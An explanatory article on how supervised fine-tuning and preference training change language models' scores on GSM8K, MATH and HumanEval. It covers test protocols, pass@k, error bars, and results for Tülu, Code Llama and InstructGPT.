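# Mathematics and coding scores of language models before and after chat training

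## The checkpoints, the tests and how to read a change in score

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The result is a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into a chat model, which answers questions and follows instructions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. Many developers release both the base model and the chat model, and a few also release the checkpoints in between.

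Much of post-training aims at helpfulness, tone and safety, while mathematics and programming tests measure how often a model gets a problem right. A program can mark these tests, so in principle anyone can test a base model and its chat version to see whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. In practice, the two scores often come from tests run in different ways, and some of the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance.

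### From base model to chat model

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole training sequence for a family of open chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The institute released the checkpoint after each stage, which makes the pipeline convenient for defining terms.

Chat training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the base model learns to imitate written answers to example prompts. The resulting SFT checkpoint answers questions, whereas the base model might have continued a question with more questions. The SFT data for Tülu 3 contained 939,344 prompts, about half of them mathematics or coding problems. Other language models wrote many of the answers.

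The next stage is preference optimisation, which trains the model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. It uses a set of prompts with two answers each, one of which people or another model have marked as better. For most of their pairs, Lambert and colleagues collected four answers per prompt from a pool of models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and they picked the rejected one at random from the lower-rated answers. This procedure does not include running code or checking calculations.

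One way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score. Its training pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. When the pairs come from everyday assistant prompts, the result is a general chat reward model, which scores any answer without checking whether it is correct. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, then trains the language model on the rewards given to its own sampled answers. The objective is

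$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from π_θ, the model being trained, and r_φ is the reward model's score for that answer. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the checkpoint that entered the stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the answers of π_θ have drifted from those of π_ref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. PPO increases this objective in small steps by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the weights.

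Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and no fresh samples. It trains directly on the stored pairs, with y_c the preferred answer and y_r the rejected one:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)\right]$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the stage. At the start both fractions equal 1 and σ gives one half. Training raises that value by making the preferred answer relatively more probable, the rejected one relatively less, or both. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that also divides each term by the length of the answer, because judges tend to favour long answers. DPO is popular largely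 because it needs less compute. In Lambert and colleagues' work, PPO runs took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one.

Neither formula has a term for correctness. If the judge prefers a neatly laid out wrong solution to a terse right one, PPO and DPO both push the model toward the wrong one. Some releases therefore add a stage with a verifiable reward, which a program assigns by checking the answer, for example by matching the final number or running unit tests. The Tülu 3 version keeps the PPO objective and replaces r_φ(x,y) with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its prompts were the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, the 7,500 training problems of MATH and 14,973 instructions that a program can check, such as to write a certain number of paragraphs.

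### The tests

GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Human writers composed about 8,500 of them, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and 1,319 form the test set. One example printed in the paper has a wrong answer. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Half of them drink 3 cans each, two people drink 4 each and one drinks 5, and the problem asks how many cans are left. The correct answer is 36 − (9 + 8 + 5) = 14, but the answer key gives 11 because the reference solution adds a stray 3 to the cans drunk. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors that break them, which would mean at most 26 in the test set. Such errors lower the highest score a sound model can reach, but they have little effect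 on a comparison between two checkpoints because both are graded against the same key.

MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A typical easier problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is seven). Each reference solution ends with the answer in a marked box, and the scoring program compares the model's boxed answer with the reference answer after standardizing fractions, units and spaces. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

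Many newer releases report a score on 500 of the MATH test problems instead of all 5,000. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI paper, introduced this subset. To get more training problems, it moved 4,500 test problems into its training set and kept the other 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation. Scores on the two versions should be similar on average, but scores on the smaller set are noisier, and a model trained on the other 4,500 problems has no valid score on the full set.

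The usual test for code is HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote its 164 problems by hand so that the solutions would not already be in public repositories. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. In one problem, the function must sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. A solution counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average.

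With only seven or eight tests per problem, HumanEval accepts some wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which keeps the 164 problems and adds automatically generated tests, and found that the original tests had passed a significant amount of wrong code. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) reports an average of 784 tests per problem in HumanEval+, while *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports about 764 added to the originals. The same answers can score lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, but not higher, so a base score from one should not be subtracted from a chat score from the other.

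Coding scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by sampling n answers to each problem, counting the c that pass, and averaging over problems

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the ratio is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all failures. Three of their problems show how much k matters. For their 12-billion-parameter Codex model a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9 on the first, 0.17 on the second (the odd-numbers problem above) and 0.005 on the third. Pass@1 over the three is their average, 36 percent. With ten attempts the chances rise to almost 1, to 0.84 and to 0.05, and pass@10 is 63 percent. The model is the same one in both cases.

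Pass@1 and pass@10 can also move in opposite directions. Ten attempts help only if they differ from one another, and training can make a model's answers more alike. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, its success rate with one guess kept climbing as training continued, while its success rate with 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes over the data and then fell. A stage of chat training that narrows the range of answers could therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@10.

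### Adding up the stages

A test protocol is the prompt format, number of worked examples, decoding method, answer extraction and problem set used to obtain a score. The decoding method is the rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The stage change is the score after a training stage minus the score before it, in percentage points, with both scores measured under the same test protocol. A stage table is a published table of the checkpoint's scores after each training stage, all measured under one test protocol.

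Write S(m, P) for the score of checkpoint m under protocol P. If a developer tested the base model under protocol B and the chat model under protocol C, the gap between the two published numbers splits as

$$S(\text{chat},C)-S(\text{base},B)=\sum_{\text{stages}}\text{stage change under }C\;+\;\big[S(\text{base},C)-S(\text{base},B)\big]$$

In an invented example, a base model scores 60 percent with worked examples in the prompt and 45 without them. Without examples, it scores 62 after SFT and 58 after preference optimisation. Removing the examples therefore lowered the score by 15 points, SFT raised it by 17, and preference optimisation lowered it by 4. A reader who sees only the published 60 and 58 may conclude that chat training lowered the score by 2 points. The stage changes would be different if one measured every stage under B, with worked examples, and then measured the effect of the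 switch on the chat model, because SFT also teaches the model to cope without examples. A stage table removes the protocol effect, but it shows the stage changes under only one protocol.

The test protocol can have a large effect on scores. Lambert and colleagues found that chat models often ignored the answer format demonstrated in their MATH prompt. When they checked three places for the answer instead of using a single rule, some scores rose by up to 10 points without any change to the models. HumanEval has a similar problem because chat models tend to surround their code with explanation, so the tester must extract the code. A base model continues the function, and the tester cuts the text off where a new function or class begins.

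Tests of base and chat models differ most often in whether the prompt includes worked examples. A base model continues patterns, so testers put a few solved problems before the real one (few-shot testing, by convention with eight examples on GSM8K) to make a solution in the same form the likeliest continuation. A chat model has learned to answer direct questions, so testing it without examples (zero-shot) is closer to how people use it. Examples can even lower its score. On another set of mathematics questions, Lambert and colleagues compared a few-shot prompt adapted from base-model testing with a direct instruction to reason to an answer. Eight of twelve chat models did better with the direct instruction, one by more than 33 points, and four did worse, by up to 8. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that the Tülu 3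 tests of summer 2024 still mixed the two styles, and that zero-shot testing of chat models had become universal by early 2025. That shift made it harder to interpret comparisons between a base model and its chat version, because the base model still needs examples.

### How large a change must be to count

A test is a sample of the problems that someone might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from an unseen larger population, which gives a simple standard error for a test with n questions and a fraction s of right answers:

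$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is √(0.16/1319), or 1.1 points, on GSM8K and √(0.16/164), or 3.1 points, on HumanEval, where a single problem is worth 0.6 points. If the errors of two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large. A difference of more than 1.96 times that standard error would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

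| Test | Problems | Worth of one problem | Standard error at 80% | Change needed, unpaired | Change needed, paired (rule of thumb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| MATH, 500-problem subset | 500 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

All figures after the problem counts are percentage points. On HumanEval, a checkpoint has to solve at least 15 more or 15 fewer problems before the totals alone are convincing evidence of a real change. The thresholds are a quarter higher near 50 percent accuracy and roughly half as large near 95 percent.

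The unpaired column is too strict because both checkpoints answered the same 164 problems, so the choice of problems affected both scores alike. The paired method counts only the problems whose result changed. Suppose accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 problems rises from 80 to 82 percent, a net gain of 26 problems. If 63 problems went from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong, the standard error of the change is about √100/1319, or 0.76 points. The gain of 2 points is then 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. If 163 went one way and 137 the other, the net gain is still 26 but the standard error is 1.3 points, and the evidence is weak. A stage table prints only totals, which are identical in the two cases, so an outside reader cannot tell which case applies and has to use the stricter threshold.

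The paired column of the table relies on a finding from Wang (2025). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, rather than √2 times as large. Two checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other more than most pairs do, so the true threshold for detecting a change between stages may be lower still. The paper also distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in the model's answers. Averaging over many answers per question removes the second kind. For a model scoring 50 percent on HumanEval, the smallest detectable difference is 11 points unpaired, 8 points paired, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

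Training adds variation that these formulas don't cover. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model three times, changing only the random seed, and the average score across all their tests varied by 2.6 points. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.3 points. They released the best run at each size, which is reasonable for users but biases the published SFT score slightly upward.

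Several small changes in the same direction can be stronger evidence of an effect than any one of them alone. If chat training had no effect on accuracy and each release's score were equally likely to rise or fall, the scores of six releases would all move in the same direction about one time in 32. This assumes that the releases are independent, which they are not if they share a base model or preference data.

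## From base model to supervised fine-tuning

The effect of supervised fine-tuning on a test score depends heavily on what the written answers in its data contain. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained their models to minimize the loss

$$L=-\sum_{t_j\in Y}\log p_\theta(t_j\mid t_{<j})$$

where t_j is the j-th token of a training conversation, t_{<j} is everything before it, and Y is the set of tokens that belong to the assistant's answers. Tokens in the prompt carry no weight. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to each next token of the written answer, and the last of those tokens is a marker that ends the answer.

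If the training answers work through problems step by step, the model becomes more likely to write out steps, and each intermediate result helps it predict the next one. It also learns where to put the final answer and when to stop, which can affect its score as much as the reasoning does. Wang and colleagues, for example, take the last number in a response as the answer to a GSM8K problem, so a base model that solves the problem and then starts a new one can lose the point unless the tester cuts off the extra text. Some of the score gain from SFT may therefore come from presenting answers correctly rather than from improved mathematics.

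SFT can also take abilities away. A model trained on answers a few words long tends to give short answers to hard questions too, and it may lose the step-by-step reasoning it learned from its pretraining text. The SFT loss, like the PPO and DPO objectives, has no term for correctness, so a wrong solution in the data counts as much as a right one.

### Worked solutions and GSM8K

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter (13B) version of LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, separately on each of twelve public datasets and on two mixtures, using the same training recipe each time. They tested plain LLaMA and the fine-tuned versions the same way, with eight worked examples in the prompt for GSM8K and none for HumanEval, which the Tülu papers call Codex-Eval.

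| Training data | Origin of the answers | Average answer, tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LLaMA 13B) | | | 14.5 | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| CoT | Research datasets with step-by-step solutions by people | 53 | 40.0 | 12.8 | 23.7 |
| ShareGPT | Conversations with chatbots that users shared | 358 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 34.1 |
| Flan V2 | Research datasets | 31 | 20.0 | 9.0 | 16.8 |
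| Dolly | Employees of the company Databricks | 91 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 16.5 | 15.1 | 36.6 |
| Open Assistant 1 | Volunteers | 213 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 31.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | An OpenAI model, coding tasks only | 68 | 13.5 | 21.3 | 34.2 |
| Self-instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| Baize | ChatGPT in conversation with itself | 53 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 28.7 |
| Alpaca | An OpenAI model | 65 | 9.5 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
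| Unnatural Instructions | An OpenAI model | 24 | 8.0 | 14.4 | 23.9 |
| SuperNI | Research datasets | 39 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 12.9 |
| Human mixture | CoT, Flan V2, Dolly, Open Assistant 1 | | 38.5 | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| Human+GPT mixture | The same plus GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca, ShareGPT | | 40.5 | 21.2 | 35.9 |

Fine-tuning changed the GSM8K score by between −10.5 and +25.5 points, depending on the dataset. CoT (chain of thought), the only dataset made up of worked solutions, gave by far the largest gain. Answer length does not explain the ranking, since CoT's answers are much shorter on average than those in Open Assistant 1, which did not change the score. Flan V2, whose answers are shorter still, raised the score by 5.5 points, perhaps because it includes a small amount of the CoT data.

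Wang and colleagues write that most of the datasets lowered GSM8K scores, and they suggest that training on data with little step-by-step reasoning made the model forget how to do it. At 13B, however, six of the twelve datasets lowered the score and six raised it. Their claim fits the 7B model better, where eight lowered it, three raised it and one left it unchanged.

Most of these changes could also be due to chance. To save time, Wang and colleagues scored GSM8K on 200 problems drawn at random from the 1,319, and found performance similar to that on the full set. At 14.5 percent accuracy, the standard error on 200 problems is 2.5 points, so two scores need to differ by roughly 6 or 7 points for the difference to be convincing. The gains from CoT and ShareGPT are well above that threshold. Among the losses, SuperNI's 10.5 points are also above it and Unnatural Instructions' 6.5 points are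 just large enough, while the other four are 5 points or less.

Wang and colleagues trained eight base models on the Human+GPT mixture, which was used for the first Tülu models, and GSM8K scores rose for all eight. LLaMA gained 15 points at 7B, 26 at 13B, 17 at 30B and 9 at 65B. OPT and Pythia, two much weaker base models, rose from about 3 percent to 13.5 and 16 percent respectively.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the eight examples in the prompt gave only final numbers, without the steps. Seven of the eight models scored lower after SFT than before. LLaMA 30B, for example, fell from 12.0 to 6.0, and LLaMA 65B from 14.0 to 10.0. Each drop is small for a test of 200 problems, and the eight models share their training data. Still, the contrast with the step-by-step scores suggests that SFT mostly taught the models to write out a solution and did little for their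 ability to calculate without one.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the mixture for Tülu 2 in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They dropped Dolly, cut the CoT examples from 100,000 to 50,000, and added several new sources, the largest of which were 30,000 examples of increasingly complex instructions and 30,000 GPT-4 answers with explanations. Because the total also shrank, from 490,445 examples to 326,154, the share of worked solutions fell only from about 20 percent to 15. They trained Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, on both the old and new mixtures. They also trained it on the new mixture with QLoRA, a method that needs less memory, leaves the original weights fixed, and trains small matrices added to them.

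| Llama 2 size | Base, GSM8K | Older mixture | Newer mixture | Newer mixture, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 12.0 | 37.0 | 34.0 | 20.5 |
| 13B | 25.0 | 53.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 |
| 70B | 55.5 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 64.5 |

Ivison and colleagues attribute the newer mixture's lower scores to its smaller number of CoT examples, which include the GSM8K training set. The large gains over the base model from both the older and newer mixtures therefore partly reflect training on problems from the same collection, and in the same style, as the test. Training on ShareGPT alone, which has no CoT section, raised the 7B model's score only from 12.0 to 20.0.

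The difference between the two mixtures is uncertain because the GSM8K scores almost certainly come from only 200 problems. Ivison and colleagues say they used the GSM8K test set, which has 1,319 problems, and don't mention sampling from it. But every GSM8K score they report is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be with 200 problems but not with 1,319, and they reused the test framework of the first Tülu paper, which scored 200. If they did the same, each score in the table has a standard error of 2.3 to 3.5 points, and the gaps between the mixtures are 6 problems (3.0 points) at 7B, 14 (7.0 points) at 13B and 3 (1.5 points) at 70B. Judged from the totals alone, a gap would have to be about 9 points to be statistically significant. The more lenient rule for paired scores requires 6 to 7 points here, which the 13B gap barely meets and the other two do not. All three sizes favor the same mixture,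 but that would happen by chance one time in four, so it adds little evidence.

By contrast, the gains from base to SFT are at least 17.5 points at every model size, far more than chance would explain. QLoRA on the same data produced about 40 to 50 percent of these gains, so the fine-tuning method can change a GSM8K score by more than the choice between two sensible mixtures does.

### Programming data and HumanEval

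The data that helped most with mathematics did not help with code. Fine-tuning on CoT lowered LLaMA 13B's pass@10 on HumanEval from 28.6 to 23.7. The Human mixture, which has no dataset devoted to programming, lowered pass@10 by 0.3 to 3.6 points at all four LLaMA sizes. The largest losses came from SuperNI, Self-instruct and Flan V2, whose short answers look least like programs.

Only two of the fourteen runs at 13B improved pass@1, one trained on Code-Alpaca and the other on the Human+GPT mixture, which contains Code-Alpaca. Each gained about 5 points, or 8 of the 164 problems, which would not be convincing by itself. But the Human+GPT mixture raised pass@1 on all eight base models, by 4.6 to 7.6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

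Fine-tuning on several other datasets raised pass@10 but not pass@1. GPT4-Alpaca, for example, raised pass@10 by 8.0 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.1. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@10, so the two scores differ in the randomness of the answers as well as the number of attempts. The same checkpoint can appear better or worse at code than its base model, depending on which score is used.

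The newer Tülu mixture kept all 20,022 Code-Alpaca examples while the rest of the data shrank. On Llama 2 it scored higher on HumanEval than the older mixture at every size, with pass@10 of 36.9 against 33.9 at 7B, 49.0 against 38.9 at 13B and 68.5 against 65.4 at 70B. The base models scored 26.8, 32.5 and 60.1 at the same sizes. The older mixture scored higher on GSM8K. Both differences are as expected from the change in the mixtures' contents.

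A base model that already specializes in code can lose more coding ability in chat training than a general one. Meta made the Code Llama models by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, mostly code, or a trillion for the 70B version. It then trained chat versions, called Code Llama - Instruct, on about 5 billion tokens (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023, *Code Llama*).

Most of the general assistant data came from the Llama 2-Chat project. It combined thousands of ordinary SFT examples with millions of answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several attempts, so SFT included some preference training. For the smaller coding part, Rozière and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write 62,000 interview-style questions, removed duplicates, and had Code Llama 7B write unit tests and ten solutions for each of the remaining 52,000. They kept the first solution that passed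 the tests, which left about 14,000 questions. Because a model wrote the tests, passing them is weaker evidence of correctness than passing HumanEval's. To protect existing skills, they mixed in some of the original pretraining data, 6 percent code and 2 percent ordinary text.

The table shows their HumanEval results beside a retest by Ivison and colleagues, who also fine-tuned the Code Llama base models on the newer Tülu mixture to make Code Tülu 2.

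| Size | Pass@1, base → Instruct | Pass@10, base → Instruct | Pass@10 in the retest, base → Instruct | Pass@10 in the retest, Code Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.5 → 34.8 | 59.6 → 64.3 | 58.7 → 64.1 | 68.9 |
| 13B | 36.0 → 42.7 | 69.4 → 71.6 | 69.8 → 69.2 | 76.2 |
| 34B | 48.8 → 41.5 | 76.8 → 77.2 | 77.6 → 76.5 | 82.5 |
| 70B | 53.0 → 67.8 | 84.6 → 90.3 | not tested | not tested |

The 34B model is the only one that lost accuracy at a single attempt. It solved 80 problems before instruction training and 68 after. This loss of 7.3 points is just under the paired threshold at this accuracy (about 7.6 points) and well under the unpaired one (about 10.7). Nothing else in the results supports a real loss. The model gained 0.4 points at ten attempts and 0.5 at a hundred, and its pass@1 on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, rose from 55.0 to 57.0. The 13B model's gain of 6.7 points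 is no better established than the 34B model's loss.

The gain of 14.8 points at 70B comes from both instruction training and extra pretraining. Rozière and colleagues trained the 70B Instruct model from Code Llama - Python, a version with further pretraining on Python code, rather than from the general base model in the table. The Python version scored 57.3 at one attempt, so instruction training accounts for 10.5 of the 14.8 points and the extra Python pretraining for the other 4.3. On MBPP, the Instruct model scored 62.2, compared with 65.6 for the Python version it started from.

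On MBPP, pass@1 rose at 7B, 13B and 34B, while pass@100 fell at all three sizes, most at 7B, from 82.5 to 76.8. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar narrowing of answers on GSM8K. On HumanEval, pass@100 did not fall at these sizes. Rozière and colleagues write that instruction training improves truthfulness and reduces toxicity and bias "at moderate cost in terms of code generation performance". In their results, whether code generation scores fell depended on the test, the model size and the number of attempts.

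In the retest, Ivison and colleagues found small losses from instruction training at 13B and 34B where Rozière and colleagues had found small gains, using the same problems, number of attempts and temperature. This gives a sense of how much two careful teams' results can differ. All four changes are about 2 points or less, and whether they are gains or losses is not informative.

Code Tülu 2 beat the base model at pass@10 by 10.2 points at 7B, 6.4 at 13B and 4.9 at 34B. Its scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, also rose from 12.0 to 33.0 at 7B, 22.0 to 41.0 at 13B and 35.0 to 54.0 at 34B, whereas Code Llama - Instruct's scores changed by only 1 to 5 points. Both chat versions start from the same base weights, so the difference must come from their training, most plausibly from the data. Ivison and colleagues could not inspect Meta's private instruction data, but they suspect it concentrated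 on general requests because Code Llama - Instruct did well on everyday prompts.

### Larger mixtures on a newer base model

By 2024, open SFT datasets had grown to around a million examples, many of them mathematics and code. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared four SFT datasets on Llama 3.1 8B with the same training settings. The datasets were the SFT mixture from Tülu 3; SmolTalk, which Hugging Face built for its small SmolLM2 models; Orca-AgentInstruct; and TuluTalk, their own selection of 808,000 examples from the first two. Their main comparison stops after SFT. They tested both the base model and the fine-tuned versions with five examples in the prompt for GSM8K and four for MATH.

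| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval+ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.6 | 6.0 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 74.4 | 12.3 | 58.5 | 45.4 |
| SmolTalk | 74.8 | 10.4 | 54.5 | 44.3 |
| Orca-AgentInstruct | 60.6 | 11.9 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| TuluTalk | 74.8 | 12.0 | 56.5 | 44.3 |

All four mixtures raised all four scores. The smallest gains were 9.9 points on GSM8K and 16.6 on HumanEval, both well above the thresholds for those tests. The MATH scores are low throughout, so they should not be compared with MATH scores from other papers, but the base and SFT scores come from the same protocol, so the changes between them are sound.

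Beyond a certain point, the amount of mathematics in the data seems to matter less. Djuhera and colleagues used a 70B Llama model to label every example by task. It classed 36 percent of the Tülu 3 mixture and 23 percent of SmolTalk as mathematics, yet models trained on the two scored within half a point of each other on GSM8K. The shares of code were closer, at 15 and 13 percent, and the 4-point gap on HumanEval is too small to be conclusive.

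Djuhera and colleagues also trained on a sample of about 100,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, roughly a tenth of it. Training on the sample raised GSM8K to 65.9 and HumanEval to 50.6, about two thirds of the gain from the full mixture on both tests. HumanEval+ rose 2 points with the sample, to 30.6, compared with 17 points with the full mixture. A small amount of data may be enough to teach the model to write a plausible function, while much more is needed before the function handles unusual inputs, but one training run at each size is not enough to confirm this.

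When Djuhera and colleagues trained only on the examples that the labelling model rated highest, about 80,000 from samples of both datasets, the HumanEval score was 48.8, below the 50.6 and 52.4 for the unfiltered samples. Adding back 3,000 examples from task types that the filter had thinned out raised it to 51.2. They treat this as evidence that variety matters, though the gain amounts to 4 problems out of 164. The parallel rise on GSM8K, from 66.6 to 69.5, is better supported because that test is eight times as large.

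The size and quality of the base model still limit how much the training data can raise scores. On SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, three of the mixtures raised GSM8K by 20 to 24 points from 29.6, but Orca-AgentInstruct left it at 29.3, although the same data had added 10 points on Llama. On HumanEval, the small model solved one problem before SFT and at most three afterwards, too few to show whether SFT helped or hurt.

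The paper's main table gives identical scores for two unrelated tests, GPQA and MuSR, in all ten columns, so at least one of those rows must be a copying error. The mathematics and code rows for Llama show no sign of this problem.

### One solution or many, and reinforcement learning after SFT

SFT data made up entirely of mathematics should give the clearest gain. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, using checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and fine-tuned the checkpoints on problems modelled on GSM8K. One version trained on a single solution per problem, and another on all the available solutions, an average of about 23 per problem. They then applied reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward on the same problems.

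In the example plotted stage by stage, accuracy with a single sampled answer rose from the base checkpoint to SFT and again with reinforcement learning. The base checkpoints were given eight worked examples, the number that produced their best scores, while the fine-tuned models were given none. The first rise therefore reflects both SFT and the removal of the examples, and because the examples were a form of help, it probably understates the effect of SFT. The second rise doesn't have this problem because both checkpoints answered without examples.

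Bansal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base checkpoints, without SFT. In a successful run from a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, accuracy rose from about 2 percent to about 18 percent. Some runs from such early checkpoints failed to improve, depending on the random seed. From 10 billion tokens onward, no runs failed, and direct reinforcement learning beat SFT with one solution per problem and matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

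SFT helped more when the data were richer or the problems harder. When training used all the solutions for each problem, SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest single-answer accuracy on GSM8K. On MATH, this sequence outperformed direct reinforcement learning at every point in pretraining. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did not close that gap, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining data narrowed it.

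## Closed models trained against a general reward model: InstructGPT, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's assistants

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic followed SFT with preference optimisation, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is PPO with a reward model trained on people's choices. Neither company released the weights of these models, so outsiders could test only the versions the companies sold access to. For every other checkpoint, outsiders depend on the scores the companies chose to publish.

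### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is OpenAI's name for versions of GPT-3 that it trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) scored GPT-3, an SFT model and two PPO models on 14 public test sets, at sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The 14 do not include GSM8K, MATH or HumanEval, although all three were already public and OpenAI had created two of them. For code, Ouyang and colleagues give only anecdotal evidence that InstructGPT answered questions about short programs more reliably than GPT-3, and they note that the sample answer they print is not quite correct.

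The training data contained little mathematics or programming. About 40 contractors wrote answers for an SFT set of roughly 13,000 prompts, then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Nearly half of those 33,000 prompts asked for open-ended writing, and none of the ten categories the contractors sorted them into was mathematics or code. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train a model with 175 billion.

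Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on four test sets in particular. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sentence that best continues a text. SQuAD consists of questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer. DROP is the closest of the 14 to a mathematics test because its questions require counting, comparing or adding numbers from a passage. In one, the model must find the second-largest age group in a city's population from a passage that gives the breakdown. The fourth test set is French-to-English translation. SQuAD and DROP are scored by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. BLEU similarly measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation.

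The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. PPO-ptx adds pretraining-gradient mixing, which alternates or combines updates that raise the reward with updates that make ordinary pretraining text more probable.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, accuracy | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | Few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
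| SQuAD, F1 | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, F1 | Few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, F1 | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, F1 | Few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, BLEU | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, BLEU | Few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

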